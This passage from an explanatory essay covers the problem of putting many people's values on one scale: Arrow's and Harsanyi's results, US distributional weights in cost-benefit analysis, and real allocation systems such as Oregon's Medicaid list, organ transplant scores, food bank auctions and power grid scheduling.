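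The figures are invented, but the three theories do require the planner to find out different things. On the first theory, the planner can watch parents shop. On the second, the planner needs to know how the baby feels, but can't ask the baby, and parents' purchases are only indirect evidence. On the third, the planner needs facts about health and schooling, and somebody to write the list and set its weights. If the planner sets the weights by surveying the public, the result depends on people's preferences again.

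Each theory has well-known difficulties. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. In one of Benjamin and colleagues' pilot questions, some students said they would choose to have been born in 1990 but would be happier born in 1950, and fewer said the reverse. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters can say that the first group would be choosing badly. John Rawls described a man who spends his life counting blades of grass, and those who believe in a list of goods can say that he chooses badly too, even if he gets everything he wants.

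Better data would help with part of this. A planner could time the baby's crying more accurately, or discover that the school already lends out towels. But two planners who had read every receipt, survey and mood diary in town could still disagree about how many nappies to make, because one thinks comfort is what matters and the other thinks people should get what they ask for.

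## How can many people's values be put on one scale?

Suppose a planner knows how Ann, Bob and Cara each rank every plan, and how large the gaps between plans are for each of them. It still can't choose for all three until somebody decides how one person's gaps compare with another's. This is premise 7 of the argument about missing values. "Utility" means preference here, except in the cases about how many people should exist, where it means wellbeing.

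| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 |
| Cara | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

If the planner adds up these numbers, X wins by 10 to 7. But it could first rescale each person's utilities so that their worst plan scores 0 and their best scores 1. Y then wins by 2 to 1.

The three people's choices fit both scales equally well, because even risky choices, like those in the Dutch experiment, can't show how one person's gaps compare with another's.

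Rescaling gives everyone the same range. With two plans this amounts to a majority vote, but with more, the result can depend on which other plans are on the list. If the planner adds a reckless plan Z, worth 5 to Ann, −36 to Bob and −27 to Cara, Bob's range becomes 40 wide, and the step from X to Y is now worth only a tenth of a point to him and to Cara. X scores 2.8, Y scores 2 and Z scores 0.5. Adding Z has changed the winner from Y to X, although Z was never going to be chosen.

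### Robbins's doubt

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics has no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In 1938 he retold a story in which an official in India explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but could think of no observation that would refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness, but said his reasons were more ethical than scientific.

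People often compare how much something matters to different people. A parent with one clean nappy gives it to the baby with the rash. If utility means how people feel, the parent may be right about a fact, and better instruments might one day confirm it. A brain scan would help only if the same activity meant the same feeling in both babies, which is reasonable to assume for babies. If utility means preference, it is less clear what a scan would measure when Ann wants towels and Bob wants nappies.

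### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a rule could use people's rankings alone to produce a single ranking of all the plans, without cycles. The rule had to work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one plan to another, the rule must rank the preferred plan higher. Its ranking of two plans must depend only on how people rank those two. There must also be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more plans.

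Majority voting fails because it can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Ann ranks towels first, then nappies, then bibs. Bob ranks nappies, bibs, towels, and Cara ranks bibs, towels, nappies. Two of the three prefer towels to nappies, two prefer nappies to bibs, and two prefer bibs to towels.

Scoring by points avoids the circle but breaks the condition about pairs. In one such system, each person's first choice gets 2 points, their second 1 and their last 0. If three neighbours rank towels first, then nappies, then bibs, and two rank nappies first, then bibs, then towels, nappies beat towels by 7 points to 6. If those two neighbours then move bibs to the bottom, towels beat nappies by 8 to 7, although none of the five has changed how they rank towels against nappies.

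Sen showed in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that knowing how much more each person values one option than another doesn't help a planner who can't compare one person's utilities with another's. He later used the example of three people dividing a cake to illustrate what rankings leave out. If each wants as much as possible, a majority will always vote to take some from one person and share it between the other two, even if that person is the poorest.

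Once the planner can compare different people's utilities, Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies, and the planner has several rules to choose from. One is to pick the plan with the higher total, which is X if the numbers for Ann, Bob and Cara are on one scale. But a planner might care most about whoever is worst off. That person gets 0 under either plan, so the planner looks at the next worst off, who gets 0 under X and 3 under Y, and picks Y.

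### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that each person and the planner are consistent about risk, meaning that they rank gambles by average utility, and that if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's score must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob each want a towel. In a joint toss, a coin decides whether both get one or neither does. In a split toss, the coin decides which of them gets one. Each has an even chance of a towel either way, so neither minds which toss the planner uses, and the planner mustn't mind either. The average scores are therefore equal:

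½ × score(both) + ½ × score(neither) = ½ × score(Ann only) + ½ × score(Bob only)

If "neither" scores 0, the score for both is the score for Ann alone plus the score for Bob alone.

Someone who cares about equality will object to this, because the joint toss guarantees that Ann and Bob get the same outcome. Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967. If there is one towel, and the planner thinks it equally good for Ann or Bob to have it, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to Ann, though many people would say the coin is fairer.

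Accepting the argument doesn't settle what the weights should be. If Ann, Bob and Cara have weights *a*, *b* and *c*, X beats Y whenever 10*a* is more than 4*b* + 3*c*. Weights of 1 each favour X, while weights of 1/10, 1/4 and 1/3 reproduce the rescaled result and favour Y, and both sets satisfy every assumption.

Harsanyi proposed finding the weights by imagining an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He thought that people who understood how biology and upbringing shape tastes would reach the same answer. Nobody has that understanding yet, so two honest judges can still disagree about whether Ann's 10 outweighs what Bob and Cara would get.

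### Money as the common scale

Cost-benefit analysis adds up people's willingness to pay, so nobody has to choose weights, but measuring gains in dollars still weights people implicitly. Suppose we could measure welfare, and a quieter street would give two households 12 units each. An extra dollar is worth 3 units to the poor household and half a unit to the rich one. The poor household would pay at most $4 and the rich one $24, so adding up dollars counts the rich household's gain six times as heavily. In Harsanyi's terms, each person's weight is 1 divided by what an extra dollar is worth to them, and it rises with wealth.

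The traditional defence comes from Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who argued in 1939 that if the winners gain more money than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The government can then judge projects by total dollars and deal with inequality through taxes. This argument is good if the compensation happens or if everybody wins about as often as they lose, but poor if the same people keep losing, which may well happen when the weights always favour the same people.

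Suppose a town can build one flood barrier. It would remove a 1 in 100 risk of total loss from either ten houses worth $400,000 each or ten worth $50,000 each. If households are willing to pay up to the expected loss it prevents, the barrier is worth $40,000 on the expensive street and $5,000 on the other.

### Weights on dollars

Distributional weights count a dollar for more when it goes to somebody poorer. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews US federal regulations, put a formula for them in footnotes to two guidance documents, Circular A-4 and Circular A-94:

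weight = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^(−1.4)

Agencies could use the weights but didn't have to. With an exponent of −1.4, doubling someone's income cuts the weight on their dollars to about 38 per cent of what it was. If the people on each street earn as much as their houses are worth, and the national median is $75,000, the barrier is now worth $3,840 on the expensive street and $8,820 on the cheap one, which reverses the choice of street.

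The exponent matters a great deal at the extremes, as these weights show:

| Income | Exponent −1 | Exponent −1.4 | Exponent −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 3 | 4.7 | 9 |
| $75,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| $1 million | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

Economists can estimate the exponent from evidence such as how much people pay for insurance. The estimate describes how one person weighs a dollar when poor against a dollar when rich. To use it to compare two people, the planner has to assume that people with the same income benefit equally from an extra dollar. This is the assumption of equal capacity, which Robbins considered an ethical judgement.

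The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the weights. Its author took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. Little is known about what money is worth to people whose incomes fall outside a certain range, and the Center concedes that its cut-offs for that range are arbitrary. It thinks analysts should agree on a set of cut-offs soon so that their results are comparable.

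Most specialists who commented on the US formula disliked it. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the weights, and *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that the nine official reviewers mostly thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised. One objection is that weighting is a wasteful way to help the poor. If a household earns $25,000 a year and owns a house worth $25,000, the formula counts the house at about $116,400, so the government could spend that much to save it. Giving the owner $70,700 instead would leave them $45,700 better off than saving the house would, and taxpayers would also save $45,700. But an agency that builds flood barriers usually can't give people money, and if nobody else does, the household gets nothing without the barrier.

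Critics also complained that the weights reflected the Biden administration's view of fairness rather than society's. They may be right, but counting every dollar equally also reflects a view of fairness. US agencies don't follow willingness to pay consistently either. They use one value of a statistical life for rich and poor, although richer people would generally pay more for the same safety, and the 2023 guidance excluded risks of death from the weighting.

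The weights survived public comment, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but they didn't last. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on 31 January, directed OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 and restore the 2003 version. On 8 April, Vought (2025) revoked the new Circular A-94 and restored its 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The 2003 guidance has no weighting formula. Under it, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, and officials decide how much that matters. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center complained in a November 2026 article, excerpted by Speck (2026) in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, that the required analysis is little use for tax and benefit rules because it ignores their distributional goals.

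An agency following the guidance could therefore have moved the flood barrier to the cheap street in 2024 and back to the expensive one in 2025, even though the houses, the river and what anyone would pay had not changed.

### Equal budgets

A planner can avoid comparing people's feelings by giving everyone the same amount to spend. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people using equal numbers of clamshells to bid for everything on an island. Nobody would end up preferring someone else's bundle to their own, because they could have bought that bundle instead. Wharton's pretend money works on a similar principle, and American food banks bid for donated food with an artificial currency.

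Tokens can also help with shared decisions. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each get 100 tokens to spread over ten decisions like the one between X and Y. If Ann puts 60 on X while Bob and Cara put 20 and 15 on Y, X wins by 60 to 35. A majority vote would have ignored how much Ann cares. The tokens measure how much this decision matters to her compared with the other nine, though, and not how much it matters to her compared with Bob. Someone who cares intensely about all ten gets the same 100 tokens as someone who hardly cares about any. (Bob might also hold back his tokens and leave Cara to pay for Y.)

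If a planner gives everyone an equal budget to spend on a fixed stock of goods, it doesn't have to judge who enjoys them more. It still has to decide whether equal budgets are fair. If Bob needs a wheelchair before he can use anything else he buys, he has less left to spend on other things. Dworkin proposed to compensate for this with a hypothetical insurance market, but the planner would then have to judge how much cover people would have bought.

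### Leaving some plans unranked

The planner could instead rank plans only where it has good reason to. With a partial ordering, it can judge that one plan is better, that two are equally good, or that it can't compare them. The most cautious version ranks one plan above another only if nobody objects. This rules out Z, since Ann, Bob and Cara all prefer X, but it can't settle X against Y. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that many plans can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off, and that choosing among them is the question of fairness. They would rather set limits and react quickly when things go wrong, as courts do, than maximise one number.

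Sen suggested a less cautious version, in which the planner allows a range of weights and ranks two plans only if the ranking is the same for every weight in the range. If the weights on Bob and Cara stay at 1, X wins when Ann's weight is above 0.7. A planner who is sure only that Ann's weight lies between 0.8 and 1.25 can therefore choose X. If the range is from 0.5 to 2, the planner can't tell whether X is better. As with *w* in the workshop, a rough estimate is often enough, but somebody has to set the range.

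### When nobody's utility is in doubt

Some conflicts remain even if the planner can measure everyone's wellbeing on a single scale. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The simplest can be illustrated with a thousand people who each have a wellbeing of 90, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living.

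1. Raise the thousand to 91 and add a million people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
2. Level everybody at 2. The thousand lose a lot, but a million gain and all are now equal. If a million isn't enough to make this at least as good, take a larger number.
3. Raise everybody from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

The huge population at 3 must then be better than the thousand people at 90. But most people also think that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the thousand people at 90 are too few or not happy enough to be such a population, the same argument can start from a larger or happier one. No complete ranking can satisfy all four of these judgements.

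A planner dividing towels among existing households can ignore this conflict, but Koopmans's planner can't, because consumption now means fewer people later. Eckersley gives health systems as another example, since they have to trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. Learning the objective from people doesn't remove the conflict if the result is still a complete ranking, so a system trained on many people's pooled ratings would face it too.

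Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives shouldn't have a complete ranking. One alternative is a partial ordering, which must leave at least two steps of the circle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would imply an answer to it. The other is to give each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so their chances of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must have a chance of 1/4 or more.

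A planner without a complete ranking still has to act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person, but he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is itself a plan, and the person has no complete ranking either. Using probabilities is more flexible, but following the likelier answer to each comparison can bring back Arrow's problem. Suppose the planner gives a one-third chance to each of the three rankings of towels, nappies and bibs. Then towels are better than nappies, nappies better than bibs, and bibs better than towels, each with probability 2/3. Eckersley's more careful rule is to take the option most likely to be best if it is far enough ahead, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Here each option has a one-third chance of being best, so the planner would have to ask.

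### Refusing a single scale

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist whom Mises criticised in 1920, thought that a socialist economy should do without a common unit. He asked whether a society should save coal or spare its workers. A society that expects to make better use of water power or the sun can burn coal freely, but one that fears later generations will freeze may ask people to work harder now to save coal. Neurath saw no way to reduce such plans to units and compare the totals, so he thought people would have to compare whole plans and choose between them.

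Aaron Benanav has updated this idea in a proposal for a "multi-criterial economy", which Evgeny Morozov describes and criticises in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. Benanav faults capitalism for pursuing only profit and Soviet-style socialism for pursuing only gross output. He would treat sustainability, good work, free time and care as separate goods. People would buy consumer goods with credits they can't trade, while firms would use a separate currency of points for production and investment. Democratic investment boards would allocate the points. A public statistical system would show the boards the consequences of each choice, such as how many homes they could build if they also cut emissions and shortened the working week.

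This lets a planner discard wasteful plans and present the rest for people to judge. The boards still have to choose, and their choices imply rates of exchange even if nobody writes them down. Suppose one board gives up 50 homes to save 1,000 tonnes of carbon, and in the same week another refuses to give up 50 homes to save 2,000. If each had done the opposite, the country would have had as many homes and emitted 1,000 tonnes less carbon. A common scale would have prevented this loss. Benanav could answer that priorities should change as people learn, but that would only justify a board changing its rate over time, not two boards using different rates in the same week.

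Morozov objects instead that Benanav still has one overriding criterion, that decisions go through the right democratic procedure. He thinks the procedure relies on the assumption that people form their values first and apply them to technology afterwards. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, for example, and people are working out what they think about authorship, teaching and intimacy while they use them. He would prefer many experiments, such as models run by cities or cooperatives, that people could try, alter and abandon.

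This makes it hard to fix the weights in advance, since a plan can change the people whose values it was supposed to serve. But the experiments also need money and computers. If a city can pay for two and receives twenty proposals, somebody has to rank them before anyone has lived with the results.

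## What happened when real allocation systems had to write values down?

Some organisations have to share out scarce resources before people agree on how to weigh values. Oregon's health programme, two organ transplant services, a network of food banks and the operators of electricity grids all had to find numbers to base their decisions on. In the health programme, food and electricity cases, "utility" means preference. The organ transplant scores instead measure part of wellbeing, mainly how long people live.

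### Oregon's formula

In 1989 Oregon decided to offer Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out. According to *Priority setting in health care*, the state held eleven public hearings and 47 town meetings before the first ranking.

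The commission produced that ranking in May 1990 by giving each treatment a score, with the lowest scores at the top of the list:

cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Net benefit was the improvement in quality of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. Doctors estimated how likely patients were to have various problems with and without treatment, and the public rated how bad each problem was. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reprints an example from a 1992 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Surgery for chronic ear infections raised a child's chance of being in perfect health five years later from 50 to 91 per cent. With the other outcomes included, the net benefit was 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and the benefit lasted 69 years, so the score was 1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69),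 or about $90 for each year of healthy life.

The public's ratings came from a telephone survey of 1,001 people. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA report, found that 38 per cent of them gave some logically inconsistent answers. Eight people rated the best state of health below the worst. Some of the average ratings were also odd. Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma took 0.114 off a perfect score, less than the 0.370 for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea. In an earlier Californian survey, losing consciousness took off 0.407.

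The OTA's explanation is that Oregon's interviewers asked about losing consciousness only in combination with other severe problems. They described somebody who was in hospital, confined to a bed or wheelchair, unable to eat without help and prone to blackouts. Then they removed the blackouts and asked again, and the analysts took the difference between the two answers as the value of avoiding blackouts. But when somebody's health is already that poor, blackouts can make it only a little worse. As with the sewing machine and the bench, the value of one item depended on what came with it.

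The commission's chair, a Mr Gregory, called the first list "disastrous" and told CancerNetwork that the computer had made nappy rash a top health concern. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, who both worked on the programme, recall that treating crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. The physician David Hadorn published the best-known comparison in 1991:

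| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Removing an appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

For the price of one appendix operation, the state could cap about 150 teeth, and the formula slightly preferred the teeth.

Hadorn thought the formula left out something people care about. He appealed to the "Rule of Rescue", the idea that people can't stand by while an identifiable person is dying if they could save them (März, Holm and Schlander, 2021, *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*). The figures were also poor. Gregory had expected to use computerised data on cost-effectiveness, but most of it didn't exist. The 1990 list that caused the outcry was hardly a cost-effectiveness ranking. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared it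 with published studies and found a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

Better data might well have moved the tooth cap down the list. But enough small benefits could still have outweighed a life under the formula, so some other cheap treatment could have taken the tooth cap's place. The bad data therefore don't refute Hadorn's explanation, but they make the 1990 list weaker evidence for it than it seems.

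### What replaced the formula

The commission started again, ranking 17 broad categories of treatment by judgement after listening to the public. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery ranked highest. The commission used net benefit only to order treatments within a category, then moved individual items by hand. The reordering was meant to favour life-saving treatments such as appendix operations (Charlton, 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*). The new list, published in May 1991, had 709 entries, and the state planned to fund the first 587. The OTA concluded that net benefit had little influence on the final order.

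In August 1992 the federal government refused permission for the plan. In a letter that Terdal also reprints, it objected that the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", because people without a disability tend to rate life with one lower than people who have it do. Oregon's lawyers had argued before the decision that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. But in the state's own test, replacing every survey value with 0.5 moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161. A move affects patients only if it takes a treatment across the funding line, and Oregon couldn't easily promise that none would, since the legislature could move the line in each budget.

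Oregon removed the survey results, and the federal government approved a revised plan in 1993. DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners' judgement then mattered more, and that it reintroduced many of the values people had expressed in the survey and meetings. The survey results had been criticised as biased, but removing them made it harder to see what biases remained.

In 2006 the commission returned to a formula. It added up scores for a condition's effects, such as suffering and lost years of health, then multiplied the sum by the treatment's effectiveness, the share of patients who would need it and a weight for its category. Maternity and newborn care had a weight of 100, managing chronic disease 75 and treating fatal conditions 40. Suppose a treatment for a chronic disease scores 10 for effects and 4 for effectiveness, and every patient needs it. Its final score is 75 × 10 × 4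 = 3,000. An equally effective and equally needed treatment for a fatal condition, with a higher effects score of 15, gets only 40 × 15 × 4 = 2,400. Anyone could now see and dispute these weights, but the commission had chosen them itself.

The ranking never saved much money. DiPrete and Coffman report an estimate that the funded part of the list cost about 90 per cent as much as the whole list, because much of the expensive care was near the top. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update* says the funding line hasn't moved since 2012. In 2026, 470 of the 641 entries were above the line.

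The federal government has given Oregon until 1 January 2027 to stop refusing treatments because of their position on the list. Under the plan in the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), the state will keep the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary. It expects the extra treatments to add about 0.7 per cent to its payments to the organisations that manage care.

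Oregon's commission lacked medical facts and a way of valuing them that people would accept once they saw the results. Computing power was not the limit, since any computer of 1990 could sort the list.

### Points for lungs

American transplant rules used to sort patients into groups, often by distance. Somebody just outside a circle around the donor's hospital could come after everybody inside it, even if they were much more ill. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, decided to replace the groups with a single score for each patient. It calls this continuous distribution. Lungs came first, in March 2023, with these weights:

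| What counts | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years with one | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |
| Blood type, height and immune system that make a match harder | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

The committee had two main sources for the weights. One was an exercise in which patients, doctors and others compared two criteria at a time and said how much more important one was. If someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival twice as much as distance, then to be consistent they should say that urgency matters four times as much as distance. When people's answers are inconsistent, the method finds the weights that fit them best.

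The other source was a statistical analysis that used revealed preference to infer the weight the existing rules gave each criterion. The old lung score gave the risk of dying without a transplant twice the weight of survival after one, and covered only one year. But the analysis couldn't show whether those weights were right, and doubts about them were part of the reason for changing the system.

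A subtler weakness of the comparison exercise is that people who say urgency is twice as important as distance may not know how the score converts either one into points. If nearly all patients get between 1 and 3 of the 25 points for urgency, while the points for distance run from 0 to 10, distance will usually decide who gets the lungs, which might surprise the people who took part.

The committee therefore needed to see what outcomes each set of weights would produce. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) say in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the tools for this had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. A committee would propose a policy, wait for the simulation results and try again. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead used the results of many simulations to train a model that predicts outcomes directly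 from the weights. An optimiser could then search for the weights that would lead to the fewest deaths for any given amount of travel. Plotting the results showed roughly how many more people would die for each reduction in travel.

This is close to what Koopmans recommended, because the committee could see the consequences before choosing an objective function. The optimiser discarded policies that were worse in every respect, and the committee chose among the rest. Slow computing had limited this process, and faster computing helped people work out what they wanted.

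*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports that early national studies found higher transplant rates under the new score. Surgeons were also learning to use lungs they would once have rejected, which may explain some of the increase.

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to patients with any other blood type. The new system gave type O patients too few points to make up for this, and they began to get fewer transplants. The OPTN changed the points in September 2023, six months after the launch.

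### Why kidneys are still waiting

The OPTN began moving towards continuous distribution for all organs in 2019. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, describes two rounds of kidney simulations in *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*. The first tried extreme policies to show the committee what effect each criterion could have, and the second tried more moderate ones. By January 2025 the committee had optimised weights, but most of its report, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025), is about efficiency, meaning how to get a kidney to somebody who will accept it.

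About a quarter of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from donors go unused. A hospital can turn down a kidney for its patient and wait for a better one, while the declined kidney deteriorates. Even if the list is perfectly fair, a kidney declined for the first 200 patients may be useless by the time a hospital accepts it. So the planner needs to know which kidneys each surgeon would accept for each patient, as well as having a score for ranking patients.

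The organisations that collect organs had been dealing with this by skipping down the list to hospitals they expected to accept. That can save a kidney, but it also bypasses the patients who rank highest under the official weights. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency told the OPTN to pause its work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with the skipping. In January 2026 HRSA was still reviewing three draft proposals, including a definition of an "offer", and kidneys were still allocated under the older rules.

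Some people also disliked the score itself. One public commenter in HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) asked whether small differences between scores mean anything. Another said the system closely resembled LYFT ("life years from transplant"), a proposal the transplant community had rejected years earlier. LYFT would have favoured the patients who stood to gain the most years of life, who are often young.

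### Five years of a liver

Before 2018, each donated liver in Britain went to a transplant centre in the donor's area, and the centre usually gave it to the patient who needed it most. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this. The scheme ranks most patients by how much a transplant would benefit them, using one statistical model to predict survival on the waiting list and another to predict survival after a transplant.

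NHS Blood and Transplant, or NHSBT, runs the scheme. NHSBT defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's expected survival over five years with a particular liver, minus their expected survival over five years on the list. Suppose the scheme has to choose between these two patients (the figures are invented):

| | Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | Years lived in the next five, with one | Gain that counts | Gain over a lifetime |
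|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Patient aged 65 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 10 |

The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one would gain far more life, because the score counts only the first five years and nearly all of the younger patient's gain comes later. This limit prevents any young patient from scoring much for a long life after a transplant.

Researchers who studied the scheme found that livers did move from younger to older patients, that fewer people died waiting in the short term, and that the death rate became about the same at every age. That is a success if the goal is for patients of all ages to face the same risk of dying on the list, but not if the goal is to save as many years of life as possible, which is what the scheme was supposed to do.

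A five-year horizon lets statisticians check their predictions against what happened to earlier patients, and it was chosen partly for that reason. It is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the whole benefit of a transplant. The choice also determined how much a young person's later life would count. A longer horizon would favour the young and probably meet the same objections as LYFT did.

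NHSBT has since worked on updating the models, which compare each patient with a reference patient. For people without cancer, the reference is a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who joined the list in 2006, and for people with cancer, it is a 57-year-old man who joined in 2009. When NHSBT re-estimated the models, it found no consistent trend across registration years, and it tested how other reference years would change current patients' scores. Updating the models could make the predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't settle how far ahead to look. NHSBT's paper on the update still defines the benefit over five years.

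The liver score takes a fraction of a second to calculate, so computing was no obstacle there either. The scheme needed a way to weigh a year of life now for one patient against a year in 2050 for another, and its time horizon set that weighting without anyone having to state it.

### Food banks that bid

Feeding America passes on food from manufacturers and supermarkets to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005, staff at the charity, then called America's Second Harvest, assigned the food using a queue based on how much each food bank had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. The food bank at the front got the next offer and had a few hours to accept it and arrange transport. The staff measured fairness in pounds of food, so a pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of breakfast cereal.

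Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago who helped design the replacement, described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Every food bank receives an artificial currency called shares, and those serving more poor people receive more. Twice a day they submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder wins. The spent shares then go back to all the food banks, again according to need. Small food banks can borrow shares, and any food bank can auction food it doesn't want. Bids can be negative, in which case a food bank receives shares for taking a load that nobody else wants.

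The prices soon showed that weight had been a misleading measure of value. Cereal and pasta, which keep for months and are hard to get from local donors, sold for many times as much per pound as fresh vegetables. Vegetables often sold for almost nothing because they rot and many food banks could get plenty from nearby farms.

The central staff hadn't known how large these differences were. They also didn't know what each food bank already had, because most of its food came from local donors who never dealt with head office. They could send potatoes to a food bank in a potato-growing area because it was next in the queue. A survey of every warehouse could have prevented that mistake, but it would have been out of date within days.

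Food banks with few local donors used their shares to buy large amounts of cheap food, while well-supplied ones bought smaller amounts of expensive food. In a later paper, Prendergast estimated that the change in who got what made the food about 21 per cent more valuable to the food banks.

The supply of food also rose, by roughly 100 million pounds a year. Food banks now had a reason to pass on their surplus, and donors could expect someone to collect their food quickly. It is harder to be sure that the auctions caused all of the increase, because every food bank switched at once, leaving no comparison group.

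The program needed very little computing because it only had to find the highest bid for each truck. The bids reflect what food bank managers want, and the managers may be wrong about what hungry people want. The charity no longer guesses how many potatoes a box of cereal is worth, but it still decides how many shares each food bank gets, and therefore how much one region's needs count against another's.

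### Scheduling power stations

Electricity grids come closest to having a central planner, because one office computes a plan for everybody. In *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the economist Craig Pirrong, writing as Streetwise Professor, scorns the idea that AI could replace markets, but he says that grid operators have spent the past 30 years adopting methods that resemble Lange's market socialism. Companies offer to supply power at particular places and times, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and others bid to buy it. The operator then uses an integer programme to choose which power stations will run, based on these offers and bids.

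Pirrong's description of the mechanism is accurate. Hogan (2025) describes the same arrangement. The day before delivery, the operator takes offers from generators and bids from buyers, along with purely financial bids, and commits power stations to run. On the day, it balances the system again and settles the differences at new prices. If a factory buys 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in advance at 40 and uses 12, it pays the new price for the other 2. According to its manual, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, also calculates the next day's hourly prices from generators' offers and buyers' bids.

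The operator needs integer programming because power stations have start-up costs. Suppose a town needs 100 MWh for one hour, and three stations make offers:

| Station | Most it can supply | Price per MWh | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 500 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 0 |

Station A supplies 80 MWh. The other 20 would cost 1,100 from B and 1,000 from C, so the operator chooses C, even though B has the lower price per unit. If a factory wants 10 more, the operator needs 30 beyond what A can supply, which would cost 1,400 from B and 1,500 from C, so it switches to B. The total bill rises by 400, or 40 per MWh. The operator should therefore serve the factory if it has bid 45, but not if it has bid 35.

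A real grid has hundreds of stations and lines with limited capacity. The operator has hours to plan the next day and minutes to adjust the plan. This is the only one of the five cases where computation still regularly limits the result, and operators accept a plan that is provably close to the best.

The factory's bid shows the operator how much the factory values the power, but most households never bid. They pay a fixed tariff, and their supplier estimates how much power they will use and buys it at almost any price. So the operator learns a lot about what electricity costs to make, but much less about what people would give up to have it. Knowledge Problem's *A Better NYT Article on Electricity Restructuring* argues that active bidding by buyers would do more than any other change to stop sellers from raising their prices.

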